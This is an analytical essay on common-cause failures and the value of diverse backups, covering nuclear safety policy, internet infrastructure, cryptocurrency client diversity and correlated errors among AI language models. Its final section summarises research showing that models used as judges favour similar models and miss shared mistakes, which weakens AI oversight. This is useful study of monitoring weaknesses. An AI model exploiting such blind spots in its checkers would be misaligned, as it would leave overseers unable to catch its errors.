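In 1993 the NRC's staff proposed a policy on common-cause failures in digital systems, and the agency's commissioners approved it with changes. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), in *SECY-22-0076*, a letter to the NRC's chair, summarizes its four points:

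1. The applicant assesses the diversity and the layers of defense in the proposed system and shows that it has dealt with any vulnerability to common-cause failure.
2. For each accident in the plant's safety report, the applicant assumes that a common-cause failure strikes the digital system and works out what would happen.
3. Where such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that will serve. The applicant has to document why the same failure is unlikely to disable both.
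4. The control room keeps displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system and different from it, so that operators can start the critical safety functions themselves.

The commissioners had softened the staff's version. They considered these failures less likely than the accidents a plant must be built to withstand, so they let applicants analyze them with realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, for example that equipment unaffected by the failure would work. The commissioners also dropped a requirement that the control-room equipment be safety-grade, the strictest class, and left the question of hardwired connections to be decided case by case.

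The diverse means could be a second protection system, equipment the plant already had, or, if there was time, an operator pressing a button. A plant had to have one wherever a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, even if that failure would add little to the overall risk. The NRC's *Expansion of Current Policy to Address Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022), a set of briefing slides, describes diverse means as the only remedy the policy offered.

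### What an applicant may now argue

In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), the staff asked the commissioners to let applicants use risk estimates to justify their designs, including designs with no diverse automatic backup. The commissioners approved an amended version in May 2023, and *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures in Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Veil, 2023) gave the staff the new text.

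| Point | 1993 | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess diversity | Of the proposed digital system | Of the whole plant, in proportion to the system's importance to risk |
| 2. Analyze each assumed failure | With realistic assumptions | With realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both |
| 3. Deal with the failure | Provide a diverse means if the failure could disable a safety function | Show that the design reasonably prevents the failure, that something limits its effects, or that it adds little risk. Otherwise, provide a diverse means |
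| 4. Equip the control room | Independent and diverse displays and manual controls | The same, or another approach if the plant is equally safe |

An applicant can now argue that thorough testing or another design measure makes an automatic backup unnecessary, but it has to demonstrate that the measure is adequate. It can also argue that the failure would have only minor consequences.

The applicant cannot make that second argument by calculating that good design has made shared software failures rare. Dorman says there is too little experience to put a reliable probability on them. The staff therefore expect applicants to assume a deliberately high probability, possibly 100%, and calculate how much the plant's risk would rise. Suppose a plant needs a safety function once in 10,000 years, and operators or other equipment would perform it 99 times in 100 if the digital system failed. Even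 if the digital system failed every time, there would be one accident in a million years. If the plant needed the function once a year, the same assumptions would give one accident a century, and the applicant would have to provide something better.

This method is useful outside nuclear power because it doesn't require a failure rate for the software. The electricity company that runs one AI model in all twelve control centres could assume that the model fails in all of them at once and check whether its staff and remaining equipment can keep the grid running.

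The fourth point changed least. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, wanted applicants to be able to use risk estimates for this point too. Dorman refused because operators could not take over from a failed digital system without separate displays and controls. They need to control functions that include stopping the chain reaction, cooling the core and isolating the containment. The NRC describes two incidents that support this caution. At reactors with digital platforms, overloaded processors blanked the operators' screens, and staff had to transfer control manually. The commissioners nevertheless went further than their staff and added, in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, the option of a different approach with "a commensurate level of safety".

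The 2024 guidance, Branch Technical Position 7-19, explains how NRC staff should review applications under this policy. It isn't a regulation, and applicants may propose other ways to comply. The rigor of the assessment depends on how serious a failure would be. A system that trips the reactor needs a detailed assessment, while a chiller that cools the control room needs a less rigorous one, because plant staff can control the temperature in other ways or shut the plant down.

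The NRC's more recent proposals are broader. In December 2025 the NRC (2025) proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, the engineering standard for reactor safety systems. In March 2026 it released two draft volumes of *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2026). In July the NRC (2026) proposed what it called its most comprehensive modernization of reactor licensing in decades. The package responds to a May 2025 executive order and contains 17 measures by Power Magazine's count, including more risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. The diversity policy had already moved in that direction in 2023.

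### The failures a backup adds

An operator that adds a second protection system has to pay for its reviews, tests, spare parts and trained staff as well as the system itself. Engineers also have to decide which system controls a valve when the two disagree, and the second system can activate when nothing is wrong.

Suppose a plant has a main protection system and a backup, and either can trip the reactor. If each causes a false trip once in 20 years, the plant has one every 10 years. Suppose also that the plant needs a trip once a year, and that the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and the backup fails independently on one in 100. The backup then cuts missed trips from one every 10,000 years to one every million years. The owner will notice the extra false trips and will probably never see the benefit, but the backup is still worth having because a false trip mainly loses electricity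 sales, while a missed one could damage the core.

For a function the plant needs only once in 10,000 years, the same backup would prevent about one failure in 100 million years but would still act falsely once in 20 years. Some false actions are dangerous, and under NRC guidance, reviewers consider whether they could start an accident. The objection to backups is therefore much stronger for functions that plants rarely need. Those are also the functions for which an applicant can most easily show, under the 2023 policy, that a failure adds little risk.

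Operating records confirm that false actions are a problem for digital equipment in general, though the data aren't specific to backups. According to the NRC, 24 of 62 digital failures at US plants between 1990 and 1993 were needless trips or other needless actions. The NRC also describes a review of 20 years of operation by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, which found only one software flaw that might have disabled a whole safety system. The flaw was in an automatic self-test, which was meant to make the system more dependable but under certain conditions could have blocked the signal for emergency cooling. Operators could have started the cooling by hand, so the incident supports having manual controls and also shows that added features can introduce risks.

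The industry also argues that diversity requirements delay the replacement of aging equipment. *Update on Common-Cause Failure Experience and Mitigation Practices* lists regulatory uncertainty and complexity among the reasons American plants were slow to adopt digital controls. Dorman accepts that digital technology makes plants more reliable, so delay can leave plants less safe. But the *Update* also lists a lack of experience and a shortage of suitable products, which a change in diversity policy would not fix.

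The Nuclear Energy Institute was the only organization to comment on the draft of the 2024 guidance. The NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) reports 35 comments, and its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* answers each one. The institute complained that the results could be badly skewed if applicants had to treat software failure as certain as well as making pessimistic assumptions about fires. The staff replied that the available data don't support a realistic estimate of the probability of software failure, though reviewers may accept a conservative estimate below certainty if the applicant can justify it. They also argued that nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of common-cause failures, so an applicant who wants less diversity must justify confidence in the design.

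The institute had more success when it asked the staff to recognize a watchdog timer independent of the main software as an alternative to diversity. Such a timer puts equipment into its safe state if the main program stops responding. The staff agreed to add an example of an alternative approach. A watchdog is far simpler than a second protection system, but it would not detect a program that delivers a wrong answer on time.

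### The EPR's backup without computers

European regulators raised similar concerns about the EPR, a large reactor of French and German design. In November 2009 the British, Finnish and French regulators jointly objected that its control and safety systems were too interconnected. The control system runs the plant day to day, and the safety system has to take over when the control system fails, so the two should not fail together. Britain obtained an additional safety system with no computers.

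A backup without software cannot have the same programming error as the main system, so it protects against shared errors of this kind better than a second, separately written program does. The backup can still share sensors, maintenance staff or a wrongly chosen limit with the main system. The British EPRs are still under construction, so their backup has no operating record.

American policy allows a diverse means to contain software if the applicant can show that the same failure is unlikely to affect both it and the protection system, and it does not require manual controls to be hardwired. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards prefers manual backups that do not depend on software. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) reports that regulators everywhere recognize the need for diversity but accept different ways of showing that a plant has dealt with common-cause failures.

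It can also be hard to know whether a device contains software. The NRC describes a plant where staff discovered, years after installation, that the relays controlling its emergency diesel generators contained software. Nobody had assessed that software as a possible common cause of failure.

### What the operating records show

*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) summarizes searches for digital failures that Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC made in two collections of incident reports. Plants filed 1,580 reports of safety-significant events with the NRC from 2016 to 2023. The researchers read the 206 that matched a keyword search and confirmed that 43 involved digital failures, 23 in hardware and 20 in software. These failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor trips. Reports of digital failures rose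 only from five in 2016 to eight in 2023, but the total number of reports fell by more than half, so the digital share rose from 1.4% to 5.6%.

The second collection is an industry database with a lower reporting threshold. It contained 636 probable digital failures from 1997 to 2023, more than half of them in radiation monitors and plant computers.

Liu and colleagues do not calculate what share of these events were common-cause failures. Two earlier reviews, by Brookhaven National Laboratory and EPRI, give the following counts.

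| Review | Digital events | Common-cause findings |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, 2005–2015 | 97 | 18 potential or confirmed failures |
| EPRI, safety systems, 1987–2006 | 49 | 27 with a defect in several redundant parts |
| EPRI, other systems, 1987–2006 | 273 | 77 with a defect in several redundant parts |

In the safety systems EPRI studied, none of the 27 defects shared by redundant divisions actually disabled a whole system. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because plants rarely need their safety systems to act. Software design was a minor cause of the events in safety systems, behind hardware faults, human error and poor procedures. A backup with different software would not prevent a technician from making the same mistake on both systems.

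Data from an international database suggest that common-cause failures are more often complete in digital systems than in equipment generally. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports ten such failures in digital control equipment, five of which disabled every redundant part. Across all types of equipment, 173 of 2,197 did so, or about 8%. Ten events are very few, but one would expect this difference when redundant parts run copies of the same program.

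Digital events also appear far more frequent in this database, with ten in 59 years of observation compared with about one per century for a typical group of components. The comparison is unreliable because 59 years is a tiny sample and countries may have been quicker to submit data on systems that had failed. Chatri and colleagues say the project will use the digital events for qualitative lessons.

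The American data are not enough to calculate a failure rate either, because the two collections do not consistently record how many devices the plants had, how long the devices ran or how often the plants called on them. In the industry database, the cause is unknown for 433 of the 489 hardware-related failures and 109 of the 178 software-related failures.

Even complete records would not answer the main question for a long time. Suppose each of the roughly 340 unexpected trips had tested a digital protection system, and the system had worked every time. This would show with 99% confidence only that such systems fail less than about once in 74 demands. Showing that they fail less than once in 1,000 would take more than a century at the same rate of trips. The NRC's staff therefore have good reason to reject calculations that depend on a low probability of shared software failure.

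## Internet name servers, Bitcoin and Ethereum

A nuclear plant's owner can buy a different backup system, and its regulator can require one. Nobody has that kind of control over the internet or a cryptocurrency network. Their developers publish a specification, and anyone may write a program that follows it. Geer and colleagues wanted Microsoft to allow the same arrangement. The additional programs improve safety most where each can do its job without having to agree with the others.

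### The root name servers

To reach a website, a computer needs the site's numerical address, which it gets from a server called a resolver. The resolver finds the address by working down from the top of the naming system. The top level, called the root, is a short file that lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com or .jp. Resolvers get this information from the root name servers, which share 13 names, the letters A to M. Twelve organizations run them, including the company Verisign, the University of Maryland and the US Army Research Laboratory. Each letter stands for many machines in different places.

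The operators of the internet's root name servers once relied heavily on a single program, BIND. In 2003 the RIPE NCC, the European internet registry that runs the K server, switched to NSD. NLnet Labs, a Dutch laboratory, had written NSD from scratch, partly so that a flaw in BIND could not stop every root server. The operators now use several different programs.

Root servers don't have to communicate with one another, so running different programs on them has little downside. If a flaw in one program stopped six of the 13 letters, a resolver trying them in random order would need 1.75 attempts on average to reach a working one. Most users would notice nothing, especially since resolvers store earlier answers and seldom need to query the root. If two of the programs gave different answers, only the resolvers that received the wrong one would be affected.

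The servers share their data. In July 1997, when root servers also held the lists for .com and .net, the company that produced those lists released corrupted copies, and many websites and email addresses became unreachable for hours. Different server programs would not have helped, because each would have served the same wrong data. The root file now carries a digital signature, which reveals damage in transit but not a mistake made before signing.

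### A corrupt routing message

Routers depend on one another more than name servers do. Under the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this information on. Two neighbouring routers keep a session open for these messages. If either closes the session, both discard the routes they learned through it.

On May 20, 2025, a corrupt message spread across the internet and made many routers close their sessions. *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (Ben Cartwright-Cox, blogging as benjojo, 2025) reconstructs the event from records that networks send to a monitoring service. The message announced an ordinary block of addresses but carried an attribute that was meant for use inside a single network and contained only zeros. A network in the middle of the path had probably added the attribute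 by mistake. Operators described the same message that day on the NANOG mailing list, in *BGP malformed update/attribute list* (2025).

Most manufacturers' routers, including Cisco's and Nokia's, filtered the message out. Juniper routers kept their sessions open and passed the message on, while Arista routers closed the session on which it arrived. Many of the large carriers that sell internet access use Juniper routers, so a customer with an Arista router could lose its connection, probably for up to ten minutes. Bird, a program that runs at many internet exchanges, did not recognize the attribute and spread it further. benjojo counted about 100 affected networks. The monitoring service normally receives 20,000 to 30,000 messages a second but received more than 150,000 a second during the disturbance.

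Neither Juniper's software nor Arista's would have caused so wide a disturbance alone. It happened because routers that tolerated the error and passed the message on were connected to routers that closed their sessions when they received it. In a network made up only of Juniper routers, the message would have travelled everywhere without closing sessions. If every router had been an Arista, the first ones to receive the message would presumably have dropped their link to the source, and it would have gone no further. But variety also limited the disturbance, because networks whose routers filtered the message stayed up.

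APNIC's *Is ‘Postel’s law’ causing protocol ‘ossification’?* (2025) connects the event with an old rule of internet design, that a program should be liberal in what it accepts and conservative in what it sends. Juniper's routers accepted the bad message but also passed it on, and Arista's were too strict to handle it. Exact rules for handling bad messages would prevent some of these failures. BGP has had such rules since 2015, but manufacturers have to implement them completely. According to Juniper's documentation, its error check does not examine every part of a message. In January 2026, MITRE's *CVE 2025 60011* (2026) recorded another Juniper flaw of the same kind, in which the router wrongly changes an optional attribute before passing it on, disrupting neighbouring routers.

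### Bitcoin and the second implementation

A router that disagrees with its neighbour about one message can reconnect a few minutes later, but a disagreement in Bitcoin doesn't go away by itself. Every computer in the network, called a node, keeps a copy of one ledger. Miners add blocks of transactions to it, and each node checks every block and rejects any that breaks the rules. If one program accepts a block that another rejects, the second also rejects every block built on top of it. The ledger then splits in two, and somebody can spend the same coins once on each side.

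Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, wrote in a June 2010 forum post that a second implementation "would be a menace to the network", because the design needs all nodes to get identical results. On this view, the original program, now called Bitcoin Core, is the specification, including its mistakes. For example, its routine for checking several signatures at once removes one item too many from a list. Any other program has to do the same, or it will differ from Bitcoin Core on which payments are valid.

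Bitcoin's history gives this argument some support. In October 2022 btcd, a small alternative to Bitcoin Core, rejected a valid block because btcd's limit on the size of a transaction's signature data was too low. Nodes running btcd stopped following the ledger until they were updated, as did some Lightning payment network nodes that used btcd's code, but the rest of Bitcoin kept working.

But having a single program did not prevent a much larger split in March 2013. Version 0.8 of Bitcoin's software had a new database. The old database limited how many records a node could change at once, but nobody had written this limit down as a rule of Bitcoin. As a result, many older nodes rejected a large block that the new ones accepted. The ledger stayed split for about six hours, until enough miners had gone back to version 0.7. Two versions of one program can therefore differ in the same way that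 Nakamoto feared two separate programs would.

The best counterargument is a flaw that a developer working on Bitcoin Cash, a rival currency, reported in September 2018. To save time, a Bitcoin Core developer had removed a check that a transaction doesn't spend the same coin twice. In versions released from 2017 onwards, a miner who included such a transaction in a block could crash other nodes or, in the later versions, create coins from nothing. The maintainers released a fix the next day, before anyone had exploited the flaw on the main network.

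Had a miner used it first, every node with the later versions would have accepted the new coins. An independent program that still made the check would have rejected the block and so raised the alarm. This would have split the ledger, which is Nakamoto's objection, but here a split would have been the lesser harm. People notice a split quickly and had already reversed one in six hours, while false coins might pass through many hands before anyone found them. (Some nodes still ran Bitcoin Core versions from before the change, so the network did have a little protection of this kind.)

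A second implementation can raise an alarm without producing blocks. An exchange could run one beside Bitcoin Core and stop accepting deposits whenever the two disagree. It would sometimes stop unnecessarily, as it would have with btcd in 2022, but these false alarms would not split the ledger for anyone else.

The current dispute is over data unrelated to payments. In October 2025, Bitcoin Core 30 greatly raised the default limit on how much of this data a node will pass on in a transaction. Opponents feared that this would fill the ledger with unwanted and possibly illegal material, and many moved to Bitcoin Knots, an alternative maintained mainly by Luke Dashjr. By that autumn, Knots ran on about a fifth of the nodes that surveys could reach.

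Knots gives its users a choice of policy but little protection from a flaw like the one in 2018, because it is a modified copy of Bitcoin Core and checks blocks with nearly all the same code. For the same reason, the two programs rarely differ on which blocks are valid. But some supporters of Knots have proposed a temporary rule that would make transactions with large amounts of such data invalid, and nodes that enforce it could reject blocks that others accept.

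Some Bitcoin Core developers are moving the code that checks whether blocks are valid into a library that other programs can use. This would let people vary the rest of the software with less risk of a split in the network, but any flaw in the library would affect every program that used it.

### Ethereum's thresholds

The developers of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency network, chose to have many implementations. They publish a specification of the rules for agreement as a Python program, and separate teams have written programs, called consensus clients, that implement it. The five main ones are each in a different language: Lighthouse in Rust, Prysm in Go, Teku in Java, Nimbus in Nim and Lodestar in TypeScript. Each works with an execution client, such as Geth, Nethermind or Besu, which carries out the transactions and reports whether they are valid.

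Ethereum has validators instead of miners. They deposit ether, its currency, as a stake. Every 12 seconds one of them may propose a block, and the others vote on which chain of blocks is correct. A checkpoint becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have supported it in two successive stages. Nobody can then reverse it unless validators with at least a third of the stake break the voting rules and lose some or all of their deposits.

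The two-thirds requirement limits how common a program can safely be. If a program running more than a third of the stake stops, the remaining stake is less than two-thirds.

| Share of stake on the faulty program | If the program stops | If it accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Under one-third | Blocks still become final | The valid chain still becomes final |
| One-third to two-thirds | Blocks stop becoming final | Neither chain becomes final at first |
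| Over two-thirds | Blocks stop becoming final | The invalid chain becomes final |

A loss of finality is inconvenient but not disastrous, because validators can still add blocks, although a careful exchange will wait before treating a payment as settled. Finalizing an invalid chain is much worse, because validators who supported it cannot return to the valid chain without losing stake. If two-thirds of them have to return at once, they may lose all of it.

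The two-thirds boundary is also less firm than it appears in the table. If no block becomes final for more than four epochs (an epoch is 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes), Ethereum starts shrinking the stake of validators who appear to be absent. On an invalid chain, these are the honest validators. A faulty majority below two-thirds can therefore pass the threshold later, as Edgington (2026) points out in *Part 2*, a chapter of an online book about Ethereum. If the faulty program had 60% of the stake, the other 40% would have to shrink by a quarter. This would take about two weeks at the current penalty rates, so the program's developers would normally have time to repair it.

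### One wrong setting in three programs

Holesky was a test network on which Ethereum's developers rehearsed upgrades without risking real money. On February 24, 2025, they rehearsed Pectra, an upgrade that required execution programs to read deposits from a contract at a particular address. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that Geth, Nethermind and Besu all had the wrong address in their settings for Holesky, so they accepted an invalid block.

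Different teams had written these programs in different languages (Go, C# and Java). The programs together ran on more than two-thirds of the network, though none did alone, so a large majority of validators voted for the invalid block and it passed the first of the two stages towards becoming final. The variety among consensus programs did not help, because they rely on the execution programs to check transactions.

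Developers found the error within an hour and quickly released corrected versions, but the network took about two weeks to recover. Even Lighthouse nodes that ran a correct execution program had trouble recovering, because Lighthouse ignores any chain that does not include a block that has passed the first stage. Its developers had to add a command to make it disregard the bad block. Nodes also store far more data while no blocks are becoming final. Lighthouse's working database, normally about 20 gigabytes, grew to more than a terabyte on some nodes.

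In Rausand's terms, the coupling factor was a value that each team had to enter separately. More variety in the code would not have corrected it. Comparing the settings in all the execution programs before the upgrade would have revealed a mismatch, because a minority had the right address. If every program had loaded its settings from a single published file, the teams would not have had to enter the value separately, but a mistake in that file would have reached every program.

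### Prysm and the old votes

Prysm failed on Ethereum's main network on December 4, 2025, but blocks there continued to become final. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, a set of reports by Prysm's developers, traces the failure to votes from validators that had probably fallen behind the rest. Each vote referred to a block from the previous epoch. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt the state of the whole network as of that block, which takes a lot of computing. Some nodes tried to do this more than 700 times at once for the same checkpoint and ran out of resources.

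Voting participation fell to about 75%, some eight percentage points above the level at which finality would have stopped. Over 42 epochs, 248 of 1,344 blocks were missing, and validators lost about 382 ether in voting rewards. Prysm's developers found a workaround about an hour and a half after the trouble began. It was an option already in the current version, so users only had to restart with a different setting. Within another three hours, participation had passed 95%.

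The same fault in Lighthouse, which had at least 40% of the network by most estimates, would have stopped finality. Offchain Labs credits the variety of programs with sparing Ethereum's users any noticeable effect. But it adds that Lighthouse may afterwards have had more than 56% of the network, dangerously close, in its view, to the share that could finalize an invalid chain. It is understandable for a validator who has just lost rewards to a Prysm bug to switch to the most popular program, but if many do so, the next bug may be more serious for everyone.

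In May 2023, problems processing old votes stopped finality on Ethereum twice on successive days, first for about 25 minutes and then for about an hour. On the second day, participation fell to 30.7%. Prysm ran about a third of the network, so it could not have caused so large a drop alone, and Teku also had trouble with old votes. Two teams working in different programming languages had both written programs that did too much work on the same rare input, much as programs by Knight and Leveson's students had failed on the same inputs.

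Lighthouse stayed up because it discarded the old votes. Prysm's developers had kept them deliberately, so that Prysm could choose the right chain if the network ever split into many. They concede that Lighthouse's method was better that day but say it would have made matters worse in a badly split network, which is a good reason to want both methods in use. However, Lighthouse was also among the programs that sent old votes when their execution program stopped responding, so one program's normal behaviour helped overload the others, as had happened with the Juniper and Arista routers.

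### A crash bug in a networking library

Programs can also share code that their own developers did not write. Ethereum's consensus programs exchange blocks and votes through gossipsub, a part of the libp2p networking software that spreads messages from node to node. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026), from the Ethereum Foundation's security team, describes how the team's AI agents found a way to crash gossipsub from another computer. The official record, MITRE's *libp2p-gossipsub* (2026), published on March 31, 2026 as CVE-2026-34219, describes an arithmetic overflow. One node can tell another how long to wait before reconnecting, and the calculated end of that wait could exceed the largest time the software can represent. The attack was simple and needed no special access.

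Only the Rust version of libp2p had the flaw, in releases before 0.49.4. Lighthouse uses the Rust version. Sigma Prime, which develops Lighthouse, issued a mandatory upgrade with a newer libp2p in March 2026. Earlier that month, it had repaired other flaws in libp2p and two other networking components. Grandine, a smaller consensus program written in Rust, also uses the Rust libp2p and was probably exposed. Prysm, Teku, Nimbus and Lodestar use versions of libp2p written in their own languages.

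Using different programming languages had helped little in Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, but it helped here because only Rust programs load the library that contained the error. The error could still have done serious damage. Lighthouse and Grandine together run on far more than a third of the nodes, and an attacker who crashed all of those nodes and kept them offline would probably have stopped finality.

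*The Multibillion Dollar Software Supply Chain of Ethereum* (2022) measured this kind of overlap for two Java programs, Teku and the execution program Besu. They shared 190 outside software components, 65% of Teku's total and 54% of Besu's. Both also come from the same company, Consensys, so a validator who runs them together has less variety than one would expect from their names. These figures are more than four years old, and most of the shared components are probably harmless, but a validator choosing a combination would have to check the component lists to know.

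### How common each program is

Nobody knows exactly how much stake each program has. *Data Methodology*, from a site that tracks the shares, explains that researchers have to infer it, for example by examining how a validator builds blocks or asking nodes what they run. Counting nodes also gives a node with one validator the same weight as a node with hundreds. The table compares estimates from *Client diversity* (2025), a page on Ethereum's official website, with the later node counts in Ethernodes' *Ethereum Mainnet Statistics*.

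| Consensus program | October 2025 | June 2026, by nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 42.7% | 54.7% |
| Prysm | 30.9% | 21.3% |
| Teku | 13.9% | 9.3% |
| Nimbus | 8.7% | 6.3% |
| Lodestar | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Grandine | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The two columns may use different methods, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of change. But Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, which uses one method throughout, shows a change in the same direction. It looks at which programs requested blocks from Flashbots, a service that supplies them to validators. During 2025, the share of block slots whose proposer used only Lighthouse rose from 26% to 39%, and the share for Prysm alone fell from 28% to about 14%. Lighthouse alone had 45% of the slots for which Flashbots received a request.

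Lighthouse's share is therefore between one-third and two-thirds on all these recent measures. A crash in Lighthouse could stop finality, but an error confined to it could not immediately finalize an invalid chain.

Execution programs look better distributed. Geth had about 40% of nodes in June 2026, Nethermind 27%, Reth 15% and Besu 12%. But Geth and Nethermind together had about 67%, so if stake is distributed in roughly the same way, one error in both, like the one they shared on Holesky, would be enough to finalize an invalid chain.

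Some validators run several programs so that they don't depend on any one. The tools Vouch and Vero can require, say, two of three programs to agree before the validator votes. This protects a validator from one faulty program and keeps it from adding its stake to the error. In December 2025, proposers using Vouch accounted for 11% of the slots Flashbots measured, and those using Vero or a related method accounted for another 11%. Running and updating three programs is reasonable for a company with thousands of validators but a heavy burden for someone with a single computer at home.

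### The work of keeping five programs in agreement

Every change to Ethereum's rules requires each team to write, test and release its own version, and the results must match exactly. The teams share a set of official tests to check this, but the tests don't cover every case. *SpecTrum* (Jeong, Dan and colleagues, 2026) looked for inputs on which the five main consensus programs disagree.

The Python specification makes this difficult because it does not list all the conditions for a valid block. Instead, a block is invalid if processing it causes an error, such as a number that grows too large. A developer who translates the specification into another language has to notice each place where Python would stop, since a program in the new language may continue with a wrong number. Jeong and colleagues rewrote the specification with 392 explicit conditions, 104 of which the original had left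 to such errors. The official tests had covered both outcomes, true and false, for fewer than half of the conditions. New tests raised this to 91% and revealed 27 cases in which the programs diverged.

Four of the 27 were disagreements between programs checking a block, which could split the network. The other 23 affected block production, where the usual harm is that one validator loses its reward because everyone rejects the block it proposed. Some of the conditions could not arise in practice. One of the paper's examples requires more than 9 billion ether to be staked, over 70 times as much as exists. The study supports Nakamoto's claim that separately written programs will disagree somewhere, but it gives little reason to think that Ethereum's programs often disagree on blocks that validators actually encounter.

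The teams must also handle reports of security flaws, which AI tools now produce quickly. Kanchan Kaur of Consensys writes that the Teku team receives about 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year and that the number has climbed sharply, according to EconoTimes' *Consensys Plans Post-Quantum and AI Defense Push for Ethereum Clients* (2026). The people who handle these reports also review code, test it and prepare upgrades, and Consensys worries that the workload will lead to mistakes.

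Many of these reports are wrong. Baxevanis says that most of what the Foundation's agents produce is false, duplicate or irrelevant, and that sorting the results takes much more work than finding them. If a report takes a day to check, one engineer would need nearly half the working year to check 100, and checking 500 in a year would take more than two engineers. Each team has to check the reports about its own program, and every team may need to check a report about the common specification.

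*Por qué la IA preocupa hoy más que la cuántica* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that the Foundation has doubled its own security team because AI finds flaws faster than people can review them. That helps every team, but each must still repair its own program. The burden is heaviest for programs with few users. Lodestar, for example, needs much the same upgrades and security reviews as Lighthouse but has less than a tenth as many nodes. If one of the smaller teams gave up, its users would have to switch programs, and many would probably choose Lighthouse.

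## Whether AI models from different developers fail together

Many developers keep the details of their models private, so a utility that wants a second foundation model usually can't compare component lists to see what the two models share, as a validator can when choosing between two Ethereum programs. Researchers instead give many models the same questions and check whether they make the same mistakes.

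In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
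| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice gives a lower figure for Hugging Face because most of its questions have nine wrong options, while Helm's have three.

These percentages measure how often two models' answers match when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. The match rate matters to an operator who compares two models' outputs, as the comparator in an A320 flight computer does, because the comparison misses only the errors on which the models agree. If two models misread the same 1,000 inputs and agree as often as the Helm models did, the comparison catches 400 of the errors. If they instead chose at random among three wrong answers, it would catch about 667.

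Two models from different developers gave the same wrong answer only a little less often than two from the same developer, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made more difference on Helm, where such agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An operator who picks the two best models available is therefore likely to get two that make similar mistakes.

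Company names can also be a poor guide to whether models will make different mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

### Models that check other models

An operator might use the second model to check the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies how well this works when the two models make similar mistakes.

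They first needed a fair measure of similarity, because accurate models agree often simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A standard measure counts only the agreement above that level:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

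Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without giving the judges an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

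Kim and colleagues found a similar bias and explained it. A model acting as a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have given the same one, so it overrates most models that are less accurate than itself. It also rejects correct answers to questions it would get wrong, so it underrates better models. A model is therefore least useful for catching the errors it shares with the model it checks.

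Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. More accurate models can still fail together less often, because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose two models each err on 20% of inputs and share half of their errors. They fail together on 10% of inputs. If two better models each err on 5% and share four-fifths of their errors, they fail together on 4%. The second model is a worse backup because it is right on a smaller share of the inputs the first gets wrong, but the operator is still safer because both models fail at once less often.

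*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested a more extreme possibility, that models are so alike that a person rejected by one is rejected by all. It ran 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models' predictions were similar, but all of them rarely rejected the same person, and even a single model's predictions varied somewhat with the prompt. This provides little evidence about systems of two or three models, because one exception among 50 is enough to prevent a unanimous rejection.

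### Hard questions and shared defects

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written programs. In the earlier example, two versions failed together 100 times as often as independence would predict, because all their failures fell on the same hard 1% of inputs. A researcher who considered only overall accuracy would report correlated errors there, but the correlation would disappear after allowing for the difficulty of each input.

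*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. The earlier studies had compared the models with a baseline that ignored differences between questions. Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the chance of a correct response from the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They estimated a separate difficulty for each answer option, to account for wrong answers that models are especially likely to choose. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

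However, the method estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If a shared defect makes nearly every model miss a question, the method treats the question as hard and the defect disappears from the results. When Jo and colleagues analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. As the researchers added other developers' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models appeared. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

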